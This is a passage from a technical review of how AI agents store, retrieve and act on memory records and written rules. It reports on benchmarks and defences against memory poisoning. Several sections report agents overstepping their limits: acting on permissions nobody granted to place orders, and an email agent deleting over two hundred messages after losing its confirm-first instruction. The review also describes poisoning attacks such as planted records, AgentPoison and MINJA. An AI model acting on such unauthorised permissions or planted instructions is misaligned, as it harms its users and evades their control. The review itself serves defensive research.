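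| GPT-4o-mini | A-MemGuard | 41.0 | 73.5 | 37.3 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | TMA-NM | 2.4 | 9.6 | 94.7 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | SAFE-Mem | 6.2 | 85.9 | 50.6 | 54.6 |

TMA-NM stopped nearly all attacks, but it lost nine-tenths of what users had explicitly asked the agent to remember, because most of those requests came with outside content. SAFE-Mem stopped nearly as many attacks and recalled more saved content than an agent with no defence.

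SAFE-Mem did less well with harmless documents that suggested something about the user. In about half of these cases, the agent later stated the suggestion as fact. This is better than no defence but far worse than TMA-NM. This kind of error is also closer to the everyday problem of an agent mistaking a remark for an instruction.

The higher LoCoMo scores do not come from the filter, which lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by about four points. SAFE-Mem also stores people's original sentences and retrieves short passages from them. With those passages and no filter, LoCoMo accuracy was 64.9% for GPT-5.6-terra and 58.4% for GPT-4o-mini. But on MPBench, removing the filter raised GPT-4o-mini's attack rate from 6.2% to 62.3%.

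In a milder alternative, the researchers let the agent retrieve records that failed the test but labeled them as descriptions only. This raised LoCoMo accuracy by about three points, but it also raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 2.6% to 6.2% for GPT-5.6-terra and from 6.2% to 19.6% for GPT-4o-mini. A label leaves the model to decide whether to follow a record, and GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, was more likely to follow one that it should only have reported.

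A third test used a store of medical queries shared by several users. One user planted records that led the agent to look up the wrong patient when another user, the victim, asked a question. With SAFE-Mem, the agent still wrote code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of the victim's questions, slightly more often than with no defence, but the check at the tool call stopped all of that code from running. Without the scope test, 44.4% of the attacks succeeded. Giving each user a separate store also stopped every attack, but it removed 71.4% of the records that harmless questions would have retrieved, compared with 2.0% for SAFE-Mem. The percentages fit a test of only about 30 victim questions, so small differences between methods mean little.

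On LongMemEval, SAFE-Mem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy from 45.2% to 58.2%, but accuracy on preferences fell from 33.3% to 16.7%, or five fewer correct answers out of 30. One possible reason is that a remark such as the earlier one about a week of hiking counts only as an attribute, so the filter removes it when a question about holidays calls for a preference. Accuracy on questions that combine several sessions also fell, from 39.1% to 33.1%.

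These results depend on how the model classifies each request. The researchers labelled 150 requests, and GPT-5.6-terra chose the same kind of statement as they did for 84.7% of them and GPT-4o-mini for 68.7%. The models matched the researchers more often on the most important distinction, between a description and anything stronger, at 94.0% and 85.3%. A language model also judged whether attacks had succeeded. It agreed with the human labels on 83.5% of 200 answers, and its errors were mostly harmless answers counted as successful attacks, so the true attack rates may be somewhat lower.

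SAFE-Mem's tests are mostly about malicious or unsupported claims. They don't measure how often the agent finds the governing instruction among other genuine instructions, which the small tests by Self-Correcting Systems tried to measure.

### When the filter removes the governing record

A ranking error may only move the governing record from first place to third, where the model can still read it. But if a filter wrongly removes the record, retrieving more of the ranked results won't bring it back. Suppose someone has filed the company's approval rule under "procurement" and the filter keeps only records filed under "travel" or "payments". The agent still retrieves the user's preference for paying promptly, but has no sign in its context window that it needs a second approver.

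How much error a filter can afford depends on how much it helps. In the test by Wang and colleagues, restricting the search raised recall from 0.432 to 0.533. If the filter wrongly removed a share *w* of the needed records, recall would be about:

0.533 × (1 − w)

This falls to 0.432 when *w* is 0.19. The researchers' own test with deliberately wrong ownership labels gave a similar result. The restricted search kept its advantage when 10% of the labels wrongly excluded a record, but not when 20% did. The policy and validity filters, whose potential benefit was smaller, failed at 2%, the lowest error rate tested. Wrongly including records did much less harm than wrongly excluding them.

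Small error rates also add up across tests. If an agent applies four separate tests and each wrongly rejects the governing record 2% of the time, the record passes all four in 0.98⁴ of cases, or about 92%. The agent therefore loses the governing record in about 8% of requests.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend filtering by authenticated ownership before ranking, applying further tests only where the labels are reliable, and logging what the filter removed and why. The log would help someone discover later that the approval rule was filed under the wrong subject, but it wouldn't stop the payment.

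A filter can also remove a record that the agent needs to judge another one. The rule "The finance director may vary these limits by written notice" concerns the director's powers, so a filter that keeps only records about making payments could exclude it. The agent would then have the director's note but be unable to tell whether it was valid, unless it searched again for her powers without that filter.

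The harm from wrongly removing a record also depends on whether the record permits or restricts an action. If the filter removes a valid permission, the agent may waste a little time asking for approval it doesn't need, but if it removes a prohibition, the agent may make a payment that nobody can reverse. A developer could therefore require stronger evidence before removing a restriction than before removing a permission.

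## Can the agent trust the labels that say what has authority?

A filter that keeps only authoritative records depends on their labels, and a language model often writes both the records and the labels. If the model saves the travel agency's claim as "Flights with this agency are pre-approved" and labels it a company decision, the filter will keep it. A label can go wrong when the model condenses a conversation or updates a record, when a record goes out of date, or when somebody plants a record.

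### Turning a conversation into a record

*When Memory Becomes Authority* tests the condensing step with 350 pairs of customer-service conversations. The conversations in each pair contain the same claim and differ only in who makes it. In one example, a user asks about a cancellation policy and mentions that their home city is Asterhaven, an invented place. In the matching conversation, the claim appears only in a third-party report within a tool result. The record "The user's home city is Asterhaven" is correct for the first conversation but is an upgrade for the second, because it leaves out that the claim came from a third party.

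The researchers gave these conversations to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with seven prompts for writing records. They adapted five from the memory systems Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Letta and wrote the other two. They didn't run the memory systems, so the results may not match how those products behave.

When the user had not made or endorsed the claim, the models omitted it in 74.0% of cases, preserved it with its source in 8.2% and upgraded it in 17.8%. So when a model kept such a claim, it removed the source about two times in three. The rates varied with the kind of claim:

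| In the conversation | In an upgraded record | Upgraded | Preserved | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third party's report about the user | A fact about the user | 39.1% | 15.6% | 45.4% |
| A procedure from an outside source | A standing rule | 34.2% | 5.8% | 60.0% |
| An outside claim nobody endorsed | An operational fact | 16.6% | 4.8% | 78.7% |
| Mixed evidence from user and tool | An unqualified fact or rule | 16.0% | 3.3% | 80.7% |
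| The assistant's suggestion | The user's decision | 13.0% | 14.4% | 72.6% |
| An outside suggestion | The user's preference | 3.3% | 12.5% | 84.2% |
| An option that a tool reported | The user's intention | 2.4% | 1.0% | 96.6% |

The second row matters most for instructions. When a model kept an outside procedure, it turned the procedure into a standing rule 86% of the time.

A model can have a low upgrade rate because it stores few claims, rather than because it handles sources carefully. GPT-5.5 upgraded only 5.2% of the unauthorised claims, compared with 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, mainly because it stored few of them. It also stored only 54.6% of users' own statements, while Gemini stored 77.3%. Across all the models, 38.5% of these statements were not stored, so condensing can lose genuine instructions as well as create false ones.

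Asking models to record the source of a claim helps if the request is explicit enough. The researchers marked the claim in each conversation and told the models to store it, which raised upgrades to 55.8%. When they also told the models to preserve who had said what and whether the user had agreed, upgrades fell to 9.9%, and the models stored about as many claims as before. The rate with this added instruction varied by model and was 0.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 29.7% for GPT-5.4 mini.

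A language model judged all these outcomes. Two other models rechecked a sample that included the most doubtful cases, and using the majority verdict of the three would have changed fewer than 1% of the verdicts.

### Acting on a record that has lost its source

The same researchers then gave seven models a single record and a task that needed it, such as filling in a profile. The models should have used the claim only if the user had authorised it:

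| What the model received | Used an unauthorised claim | Used an authorised claim |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim and a general warning about unreliable records | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with its source in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim and a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim, its source and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

When given only the claim, the models used authorised and unauthorised claims equally often, because nothing in the record distinguished them. The general warning made the models more cautious about both. Words such as "a third-party report says" helped only a little. A correct label, with an explanation of what each label permits, removed most of the errors, but GPT-5.4 mini still used 33.1% of the unauthorised claims when the label was the only sign of their source.

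### Updating a stored permission

A correct record can become wrong when the agent updates it. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) studies stored permissions that change without anyone authorising the change. The test used 36 invented cases in procurement, cybersecurity and finance, none involving an attacker. Seven models, including Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.2 and Grok 4.3, wrote and updated the permissions as new messages arrived. Another model, either GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek V4 Pro, then received a request and the stored permissions, but not the original messages. Software that tracked the true permissions determined whether each action was allowed.

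In one case, an approver let a buyer spend up to 9,500 dollars on computing and storage credits. Later messages mentioned an old figure of 18,000 dollars, which a data migration had copied into the purchasing system. These messages came from people and systems with no power to approve spending. The writing model still raised the limit to 18,000 dollars and added managed support to the permission. The acting model then placed two orders that nobody had authorised.

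Errors like this were rare when the writing model read the whole history at once and common when it updated the permissions in stages. The table shows how often the acting model carried out unauthorised and legitimate requests, with permissions stored in a structured format:

| Requests carried out | Procurement | Cybersecurity | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised, whole history at once | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
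| Unauthorised, updates in stages | 26.6% | 10.5% | 45.9% |
| Unauthorised, updates with an instruction | 8.5% | 20.4% | 11.8% |
| Legitimate, updates in stages | 96.2% | 88.4% | 98.8% |
| Legitimate, updates with an instruction | 98.5% | 78.7% | 99.4% |

The errors came from the false stored permissions, not from the acting models. In 390 trials with a false permission, the models took the unauthorized action 386 times. When the researchers replaced the false permission with the true one and repeated the same requests, the models took that action once. A more careful acting model would have had little information to detect the error, because the record listed the action as allowed.

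Cerruti and colleagues investigated what misled the writing models by generating procurement histories that differed only in how many later messages repeated an old permission. The final record authorised 0.5% of the unauthorised requests when no messages repeated the permission, 17.5% when two did, and 13.4% when four did. Each model ran only once on each history, so the drop from 17.5% to 13.4% may not mean much.

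An agent's own log can also lead a model to record permissions that nobody gave. In one run, the acting model correctly referred an unauthorised $5,700 coffee order to a person. The software logged the referral, and the writing model read the log entry as permission for the order. Over three rounds of requests, the writing models created 171 permissions based only on such entries, compared with 4 when the entries were neutral notices. They also lost genuine permissions, and the share of legitimate requests that the acting model carried out was 14.3 percentage points lower than with the neutral notices.

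Restrictions can disappear too. The same paper cites a February 2026 news report about an email agent whose owner had told it to confirm before acting. The agent lost this instruction when it condensed its context, and deleted more than two hundred messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

### When a plain instruction makes things worse

The instruction in the table told the writing models to record only permissions that an authorised approver had granted, whatever anyone else said. It removed most of the unauthorised actions in procurement and finance without blocking legitimate ones. In cybersecurity, it nearly doubled the number of unauthorised actions, and six of the seven writing models did worse.

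The cybersecurity errors had a different cause. A security officer issues a signed order that replaces the entire list of permissions, and the writing model has to save the new list in a strict format and within a size limit. If the software rejects two attempts, it keeps the old list, including permissions the officer has just revoked. The models had not confused the officer with anyone else, so telling them who has authority couldn't fix the problem.

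The instruction also made failed updates more common. In a smaller test with four writing models, doubling the size limit cut unauthorised actions from 12.5% to 1.6% without the instruction, but only from 14.5% to 8.2% with it. The updates that were still rejected were badly formed, and Cerruti and colleagues could not explain why the instruction caused more of them.

A developer could reduce the danger by suspending the old permissions whenever an update fails. The agent would then ask for approval more often than necessary, but it wouldn't act on a permission that somebody had tried to revoke.

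### Outdated restrictions that nobody checks

A record can also become wrong without anyone changing it. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six stored records about a business, each with a link to its source document. One record stated that a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and must not be used again. A later document had withdrawn this ban, but the record still contained it. The record's link was still correct because the record did come from the older document.

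Before deciding how to respond to a competitor's price cut, the agents could choose two of the six records and read the documents behind them. If they chose the right record, the archive returned the older document together with its replacement. Across six models, the agents checked the record containing the ban in 20.1% of 900 runs, compared with 66.9% when the same record contained no ban. The study doesn't establish why, but the agents may treat a firm prohibition as settled.

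The agents could use a correction to an outdated ban but seldom looked for it. In the 150 runs where the ban was out of date and the agents chose their own checks, they followed the ban 116 times and chose the newly permitted discount 34 times. When the experimenter used one of the two checks to show them the ban's replacement, they chose the discount in 145 of 150 runs.

A later experiment with the same models tested whether a hint would direct the checks better. Three of the six records now stated a restriction, and only one restriction was out of date. With a single check allowed, the agents chose the outdated restriction this often, in 300 runs per row:

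| Guidance | Checked the outdated restriction |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| The date of the latest document behind each record | 2.7% |
| A rule to prefer the oldest records | 0.3% |
| A rule to prefer records that limit one of the available options | 43.7% |
| The rule about limits, plus dates | 98.7% |

Dates alone added only 2.3 percentage points. The agents could tell from the dates that three documents had newer versions, but not which new version mattered. The rule about limits helped much more, although an agent picking at random among the three restrictions would have been right 33% of the time. Results with this rule ranged from 12% to 96% across models.

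The 98.7% is an upper limit on what to expect in practice. In that condition, the rule also required a newer document, and only the outdated restriction matched the whole description. In an office's document store, many restrictions might be followed by newer documents, most of which change nothing.

With two checks, the rule about limits raised the rate from 10.0% to 99.7% on its own. But Nakayashiki used stores of only six records, and the outdated restriction always concerned the most tempting option. An agent with hundreds of restrictions couldn't check them all. The rule also wouldn't direct an agent to check an outdated permission, which could be more dangerous than an outdated restriction. An agent may spend money without approval if it trusts an old payment exemption, whereas trusting the old discount ban only makes it miss an opportunity.

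### Records that somebody plants

Someone who wants to mislead an agent must get a record into the store and then get the agent to retrieve it. BM25 and dense retrieval both score a record's text, which the attacker chooses. A record that repeats the words of an expected question and reads like its answer can therefore rank high under either method or a hybrid of the two.

A planted record can outrank a genuine rule, just as the note about the heart pill outranked the medication policy, because the planted record needs to match only one situation. Adding everyday words to the rule helps less here, since an attacker can use the same words.

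Some attacks target retrieval and others target storage. *When Memory Becomes Authority* describes AgentPoison, which optimises the phrases that cause an agent to retrieve planted records, and MINJA, which adds records to a store using only ordinary queries. An attacker may not need to forge a label, because an agent that reads a procedure on a web page and saves it as a standing rule gives it false authority. The planted claim can even be true and contain no command, so software that scans for malicious instructions may miss it.

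Recent work on defences usually measures how many attacks succeed and how much useful behaviour remains, as SAFE-Mem's tests did. But an attack succeeds only if the agent stores a planted record, retrieves it and acts on it. The success rate doesn't show how high planted records ranked, so it can't show whether BM25 or dense retrieval is easier to mislead.

### Labels that the writing model cannot set

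One remedy is to establish each record's source when the agent saves it and have software derive the label from that source. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, one model wrote the records and another identified the message each record came from. Software then used that message's role to assign the label, treating anything the user said as authorised but nothing from a tool.

The labels matched those from a separate reference model for 98.7% of 4,453 records. Across the 350 pairs, unauthorised actions fell from 59 to zero, and authorised ones rose from 139 to 140. The result is encouraging, but the pairs come from only 50 base conversations. The study treats those conversations as the sample, so the true error rate could be as high as about 7%.

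Like SAFE-Mem's labels, a label based only on a message's role doesn't show what each person in a company may decide.

A developer could give every record the lowest authority of anything in the conversation, which avoids relying on a model to identify the record's source. When the researchers tried this, the agents used only 5.1% of unauthorised claims, but also only 5.1% of authorised ones. Nearly every conversation contains some tool output, so nearly every record got the lowest label.

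Cerruti and colleagues tested a filter that keeps a permission only if every message the permission cites came from somebody who may grant one. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3% overall, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, and to 12.8% in procurement. The writing models had often cited a colleague's message alongside the approver's, so the filter deleted valid permissions. It also doesn't check whether the approver's message supports the permission, so a permission that cites an unrelated message from the right person would pass.

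The filter had no effect in cybersecurity, because the right officer had granted the false permissions there and later revoked them. A record of who granted a permission doesn't show whether it is still in force.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature makes later changes to a record detectable. The director's software computes the signature from the exact text of her note and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. If somebody changes "8,000 dollars" to "80,000 dollars", the check fails. The travel agency also can't produce a valid signature in her name without her secret key.

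This would stop a forger and reveal any alteration in the store, but several gaps remain:

- The signature shows that the director wrote the note, not that the company lets her make exceptions.
- It covers only the exact text. If the agent condenses the note, the signature no longer applies, and a new one from the agent would prove only that the agent wrote the summary.
- It doesn't reveal missing records. If someone deletes the board's cancellation of the exemption, every remaining signature is still valid.
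- It doesn't limit reuse. An approval for one payment could accompany a second request unless the signed text names the payment.

A signed record can also be out of date. If the board cancels the exemption in June, the director's signature from March is still valid. She could put an expiry date in the signed text, but that wouldn't help if the board acted before then, so the agent would also have to check a current list of cancelled permissions.

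The cybersecurity cases show a related problem, although their orders are only described as signed, with no actual cryptography. The officer's new order was genuine, but the agent failed to save it and kept following the old one. Verifying signatures would not have caught this error, because both orders would have passed.

### Going back to the source

The agent can also compare a stored record with the messages it came from. Cerruti and colleagues had the writing models discard the stored permissions after every third group of messages and rebuild them from the full history. Unauthorised actions fell to 5.6% in procurement, 6.6% in cybersecurity and 0.7% in finance. The acting model carried out about as many legitimate requests as before, or more. This was the only remedy they tested that worked in all three fields, but the writing models had to read up to three times as much text.

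The timing of the rebuild mattered. In the procurement cases where most errors occurred, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild, and 38.0% with no rebuild. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference between the last two may be chance. An agent can't know in advance when the last misleading message will arrive. Rebuilding just before an important action, such as a large payment, would avoid that problem, but the agent would have to read the history again each time.

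A full history is useful only if it contains the latest decision. If the board cancelled the director's exemption at a meeting and nobody told the agent, rebuilding would restore the exemption from her original note, and checking that note would confirm it. In Nakayashiki's experiment, the archive always returned the newer document with the older one, which made the correction easy to find. In an ordinary office, somebody has to link the newer document to the older one, or the agent has to ask the person or system that holds the current decision.

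## What changes when the agent searches for itself and must then act?

Most of the searches described so far run once, and the model has to work with whatever records they return. Many agents instead have search as a tool, so the model can write a query, read the results and then write another. Some agents have no retriever and search the store as a folder of files, using command-line tools such as grep, which prints every line that contains a given piece of text.

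### Errors that a second search can repair

Searching again helps when the first results show that something is missing. If "Wi-Fi password" returns nothing useful, the agent can try "network credentials". If the top five results are all emails from travel agencies, it can ask for the next twenty or search for "payment approval rules".

Being able to search again doesn't help an agent that has no reason to do so. When a user asks how strong their heart pill is, the first search may return "The heart pill is 25mg", which looks like a complete answer. Nothing in that note suggests that a policy requires the agent to check the prescription label. Similarly, nothing in a note containing an old Wi-Fi password shows that the password is out of date.

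Extra searches may also fail for the same reason as the first. If each search had an independent 50% chance of finding the medication policy, all three would miss it only 12.5% of the time. But three queries about the strength of a pill are far from independent, so the actual miss rate could be close to 50%.

The agent at least knows what it is about to do, so a developer can require it to search for rules about that kind of action before acting, for example "rules about stating medication doses". An agent with access to files can also list their names and may notice one called "medication-policy" without having searched for it. This depends on informative file names and would be impractical with tens of thousands of files.

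Agents that can search repeatedly don't always do so. *Group of Skills* (2026), a study of how agents find written procedures, let agents query a library as they worked. In one repeat of its tests on the SkillsBench benchmark, every run using either the paper's own method or a rival method issued exactly one query.

### A bank whose rules the agent has to find

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can find the rules and then act on them. The agent handles customer service for an invented bank and starts without the bank's policies. These are spread over 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens in total, which also contain product terms and internal procedures. Each of the 97 tasks is a conversation with a customer, played by GPT-5.2. A task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls on average, and the agent succeeds only if the bank's database ends up in the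 right state.

The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, and the agent can use one only after finding it there. Their names end in a number, as in `get_closure_reason_history_8293`, which makes them almost impossible to guess. An agent that misses the document therefore can't carry out the procedure.

In one task, a customer wants to close a credit card because of its annual fee. Under the bank's procedure, the agent must check for disputes, replacement cards on order, the age of the account and any unpaid balance. The customer owes $75, which the agent has to collect first. The agent must then check whether, in the past year, the bank has already tried to keep this customer, and must ask why the customer is leaving and log the reason. The bank can waive the fee for a year if a customer of at least two years objects to it. This customer would accept a waiver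 but doesn't know one exists, so the agent can learn of it only from the procedure.

With BM25 and dense retrieval, each search returned ten documents, and the agent could search as often as it liked. In the terminal condition it searched the documents as files. In the last condition, the researchers put all the required documents in the context window. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on a single attempt:

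| Model | BM25 | text-embedding-3-large | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Terminal | Documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 24.48 | 23.45 | 24.74 | 25.52 | 32.73 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 9.54 | 8.25 | 12.37 | 11.60 | 15.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.78 | 18.30 | 19.59 | 24.74 | 39.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.75 | 17.53 | 17.78 | 22.42 | 33.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.66 | 12.89 | 12.89 | 15.72 | 33.25 |
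| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.56 | 18.56 | 18.56 | 20.62 | 36.34 |
| Average of these rows | 16.8 | 16.5 | 17.7 | 20.1 | 31.9 |

The paper prints slightly different averages, including 19.2 for the terminal, but the order of the methods is the same.

BM25 and the two embedding models perform almost equally well. The percentages are consistent with four attempts at each task, or 388 runs per result. The best result, 25.52%, would then be 99 successes, compared with 95 for BM25 with the same model. The terminal's average advantage is statistically significant, but it comes from recent models with high reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 did slightly better with one of the embedding models than with the terminal.

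The agents partly made up for weaker retrieval by searching more. They averaged about 10 searches per task with dense retrieval, 11.4 with BM25 and 14.5 with grep. Shi and colleagues expect the retriever to matter more in products that allow only one or a few searches. Most of the memory tests described earlier have the same limit.

Retrieval depended heavily on the model's queries. With text-embedding-3-large, Claude Opus 4.5 retrieved 57% of the required documents at some point in the conversation, while GPT-5.2 without reasoning retrieved 28%. The researchers also removed the need to search by putting all 698 documents in the context window of models that had room for them, but the best success rate was only about 12%. With no documents, the average success rate was about 2%.

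Even the best agents were unreliable. None completed more than 13.40% of tasks in all four attempts, or more than 26.80% when given the documents.

### Finding a rule and applying it

The best result is 25.52% with search and 39.69% with the documents supplied, but these come from different models. Supplying the documents added 7.2 percentage points to the best search result for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, and 15 points for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus failed 75% of the time when it searched with the terminal and 60% with the documents supplied, so perfect retrieval would have removed only about a fifth of its failures. For GPT-5.2 it would have removed about a tenth.

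These models therefore had more trouble applying the rules than finding them, at least on these tasks. The comparison probably overstates the effect of retrieval, because supplying the documents also removes every distractor and shortens the conversation.

The scoring is strict, however, so a low score doesn't mean an agent misapplies most rules. An agent that got each tool call right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would complete a task of 9.5 calls only 37% of the time.

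Several of the difficulties would remain after a perfect search:

- *Order.* A customer asks to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the agent has to deal with the dispute first. Many agents followed the customer's order.
- *Unverified claims.* The system reports that a dispute is still under review, and the customer then says that the bank has approved it. Many agents applied the credit without checking.
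- *Tempting data.* One procedure tells the agent to recalculate a customer's rewards and ignore the "expected rewards" figure stored with the dispute. Like the note about the heart pill, that figure answers the question and has no authority.
- *Expired rules.* Four promotion notices favour different accounts, and the October ones ended two days before the conversation.

Shi and colleagues had language models explain the failed runs and grouped the explanations. Unwarranted assumptions and inefficient searches together accounted for about 23%, misjudged combinations of products for 14.5%, actions in the wrong order for 5% and unverified claims for 4%. Unwarranted assumptions can make an agent miss a rule without noticing. When asked which account had the best referral bonus, many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards and recommended several, although the documents also described bonuses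 for other accounts.

Better guidance on applying rules can't replace finding them. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) gave an agent three files of guidance for the same bank, covering conversations, banking procedures and search. The guidance helped when the right documents were in the context window, but noisy embedding search sharply reduced the performance of every agent tested.

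Newer models do considerably better. In Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a later update from the company behind the benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 37.4% on a single attempt and 20.6% for success in all four attempts, with BM25, dense retrieval and a terminal all available. It made 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2. According to Sierra, weak agents search at the start and then rely on those results, while strong ones search again when the conversation changes. For example, if a customer mentions a medical emergency, a strong agent looks for a procedure that covers it, and so may find a rule it had no reason to look for earlier.

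The highest published scores are in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run. As of 1 December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%, so even the best agents listed fail about half the tasks. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from March, partly because Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a newer version of the benchmark in August. Some of the latest models may be missing because, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the benchmark is no longer one of the nine in the company's main index.

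### Reading the files directly

As in the bank test, an agent did better with a terminal on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult questions that require combining clues scattered across a collection of documents. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 69.0% of the questions correctly with a dense retriever and 80.0% with grep, file reading and other command-line tools instead. Switching to these tools also cut the cost of the whole test from $1,440 to $1,016.

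The improvement came mainly from the agent making better use of the documents it reached, rather than from reaching more of the needed ones. It could search inside a document for an exact phrase, read the surrounding lines and then follow up a name it found there. An office agent could do the same with a long finance policy by searching for "second approver" and then reading upwards to see which payments the section covers.

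Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, show why an agent may need to read upwards from the passage it finds. They asked 51 questions about a 780-page government financial report. Its figures are in lakh (100,000) or crore (10 million), and the heading that gives the unit is typically 13 lines above the figure. Systems that split a document into short chunks can separate a number from its unit, and could likewise separate a rule from the heading "Contractors only".

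The agent, which could search for exact words, view the outline and read any range of lines, answered 30 of the 51 questions. Dense retrieval answered 8, or 18 with the best settings. When the agent could search repeatedly but only through a tool that returned the top results, it answered 14, so repetition alone did not produce the gain. However, a single keyword lookup with BM25 had a score statistically indistinguishable from the agent's. The test therefore supports matching exact words in documents full of similar numbers, but it doesn't show that agent-led search is better than a single lookup.

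### Better search words or a better search method

Software projects allow a much larger comparison, because the history of each project shows which files a programmer edited to make a change. In November 2026, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings vs. Grep*, used 1,265 descriptions of changes to ten Python projects as queries, and scored each method on how near the top it ranked the edited files. A perfect ranking scores 1:

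| Source of the description | Queries | Dense | BM25 | BM25 with added code terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected issue reports | 472 | 0.532 | 0.498 | 0.613 |
| Programmers' own text, 2026 | 288 | 0.597 | 0.539 | 0.651 |
| Programmers' own text, 2023 | 138 | 0.544 | 0.455 | 0.603 |
| Programmers' own text, 2022 | 367 | 0.572 | 0.447 | 0.635 |

Dense retrieval did better on average with the original descriptions, but part of its usual lead in such tests comes from how researchers set up BM25. On the issue reports, dense retrieval led by 0.121 when BM25 searched short chunks of code and by 0.034 when BM25 searched whole files.

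BM25 also beat dense retrieval outright on 24% of the issue reports and 21% of the 2026 descriptions. Small changes in wording could decide which method did better. For one change to the pandas library, when the description used the code's own terms, BM25 ranked the right file first and dense retrieval ranked it seventh. With the programmer's original title, dense retrieval ranked the file first, but BM25 ranked it eighth because the words "DOC" and "docs" led BM25 to favor documentation files.

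An agent would benefit from knowing which method to use for each query, but nothing Xue and colleagues tried could predict this. Their classifiers and two language models scored between 0.47 and 0.54 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. They then developed about 30 programs for choosing a method and tested the most promising one on 539 new queries. It scored 0.005 higher than always merging the two rankings, while perfect choices would have scored 0.077 higher. Deng's attempts to choose between the methods for an agent's memory failed similarly.

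Adding words to the query worked much better. A language model read each description and wrote down function names, file names and error terms that the code might contain. This raised BM25's score by 0.11 to 0.19 and dense retrieval's by only 0.03 to 0.07. Adding ordinary descriptive phrases did not have this effect. An agent that chooses its own search terms can also guess such names and terms, which may explain why coding agents manage well with grep.

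It is less clear that this would work for a company's private rules, which are harder for a model to guess than function names in a public project.

Xue and colleagues also tested complete agents. With one language model and 96 tasks, they compared a shell with grep, a word-matching index, a dense index and a program that chose between them. The share of tasks in which the agent edited exactly the right files varied by only about 0.04. On 30 of the tasks, they compared four setups using three language models, and the share ranged from 0.03 (one task) to 0.30 (nine tasks). Changing the model therefore mattered far more than changing the search tool, although 30 tasks are too few to measure the difference precisely. They also didn't check whether the edits worked.

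### Choosing a procedure from a large library

A *skill* is a written procedure that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as editing a spreadsheet without losing its formatting. Choosing a skill is similar to finding a governing instruction, because a large library holds many procedures on nearly the same subject and the choice affects what the agent does. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) distinguishes retrieving candidate skills from selecting the one to use. The selected skill must also suit the current situation, its preconditions must be met, and using it may have side effects.

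*SkillSeek* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that public collections now hold more than 230,000 skills. It compares two ways of choosing skills on the 89 tasks in SkillsBench. In one, a language model rewrites the query and refines the candidates for each task. In the other, an ordinary dense search produces a list and a small cross-encoder reorders it. Both did about equally well, but the ordinary search reduced the total cost per trial from $51.30 to $27.54, which was within fifty cents of the cost of using no skills.

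Yang and colleagues attribute this to skills that the first search misses and that neither method can recover. With only 89 tasks, a small difference in success could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result tempers the finding from BrowseComp-Plus, where agent-led search did much better. The two results may differ partly because an agent can often tell from a task what kind of procedure it needs, whereas with a research question it must find one clue before it can look for the next.

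Two larger benchmarks focus on the search itself. *SkillRet* (2026) uses 16,129 public skills and finds that even the strongest ready-made retriever does poorly. In a separate test on command-line tasks, retrieved skills cut costs by 10% without reducing success. SRA-Bench, used to evaluate *SkillBrowser* (2026), includes 622 correct skills among 26,262 candidates. *SkillBrowser*'s method can return nothing, for example when every skill lacks a required capability. That is safer than always returning the closest few, since an agent may follow a procedure just because the search returned it.

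A ranked list also can't show that one procedure must come before another. *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries* (2026) therefore builds a graph of which skills are prerequisites for others in a working library of 690 skills. Links like these could have helped the bank's agents deal with the dispute before the credit limit.

### What a log must record

To show that a retrieved instruction caused an action, an evaluator needs to know what the agent would have done without it. No log can record that directly, but it can record enough to run the decision again. For each action, it needs:

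- the queries, the records that came back, the version of each record, and anything that a filter removed;
- the full contents of the context window when the model chose the action;
- the exact tool call, with its inputs and result;
- the version and settings of the model, and the definitions of its tools.

A list of retrieved records can't replace the second item. In the bank test, the software deleted the oldest quarter of the search results when a conversation outgrew the context window. This was rare, but it meant an agent could retrieve a rule early and no longer have it when it acted.

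Some systems already record more than the search. *Learning by Doing* (2026) states that retrieving a skill is not evidence of using it. Its software logs each use separately and links the version of the skill to the record of the task. That link would help a developer find every task that used a faulty version, but it doesn't show that the agent would have acted differently without the skill.

Tamang and colleagues can replay each search and automatically check whether every figure in an answer appears in the text the agent read. This check is useful for facts but weaker for actions, because the amount in a payment might appear in the request, the invoice and the approval rule, and a match wouldn't show which one the agent followed.

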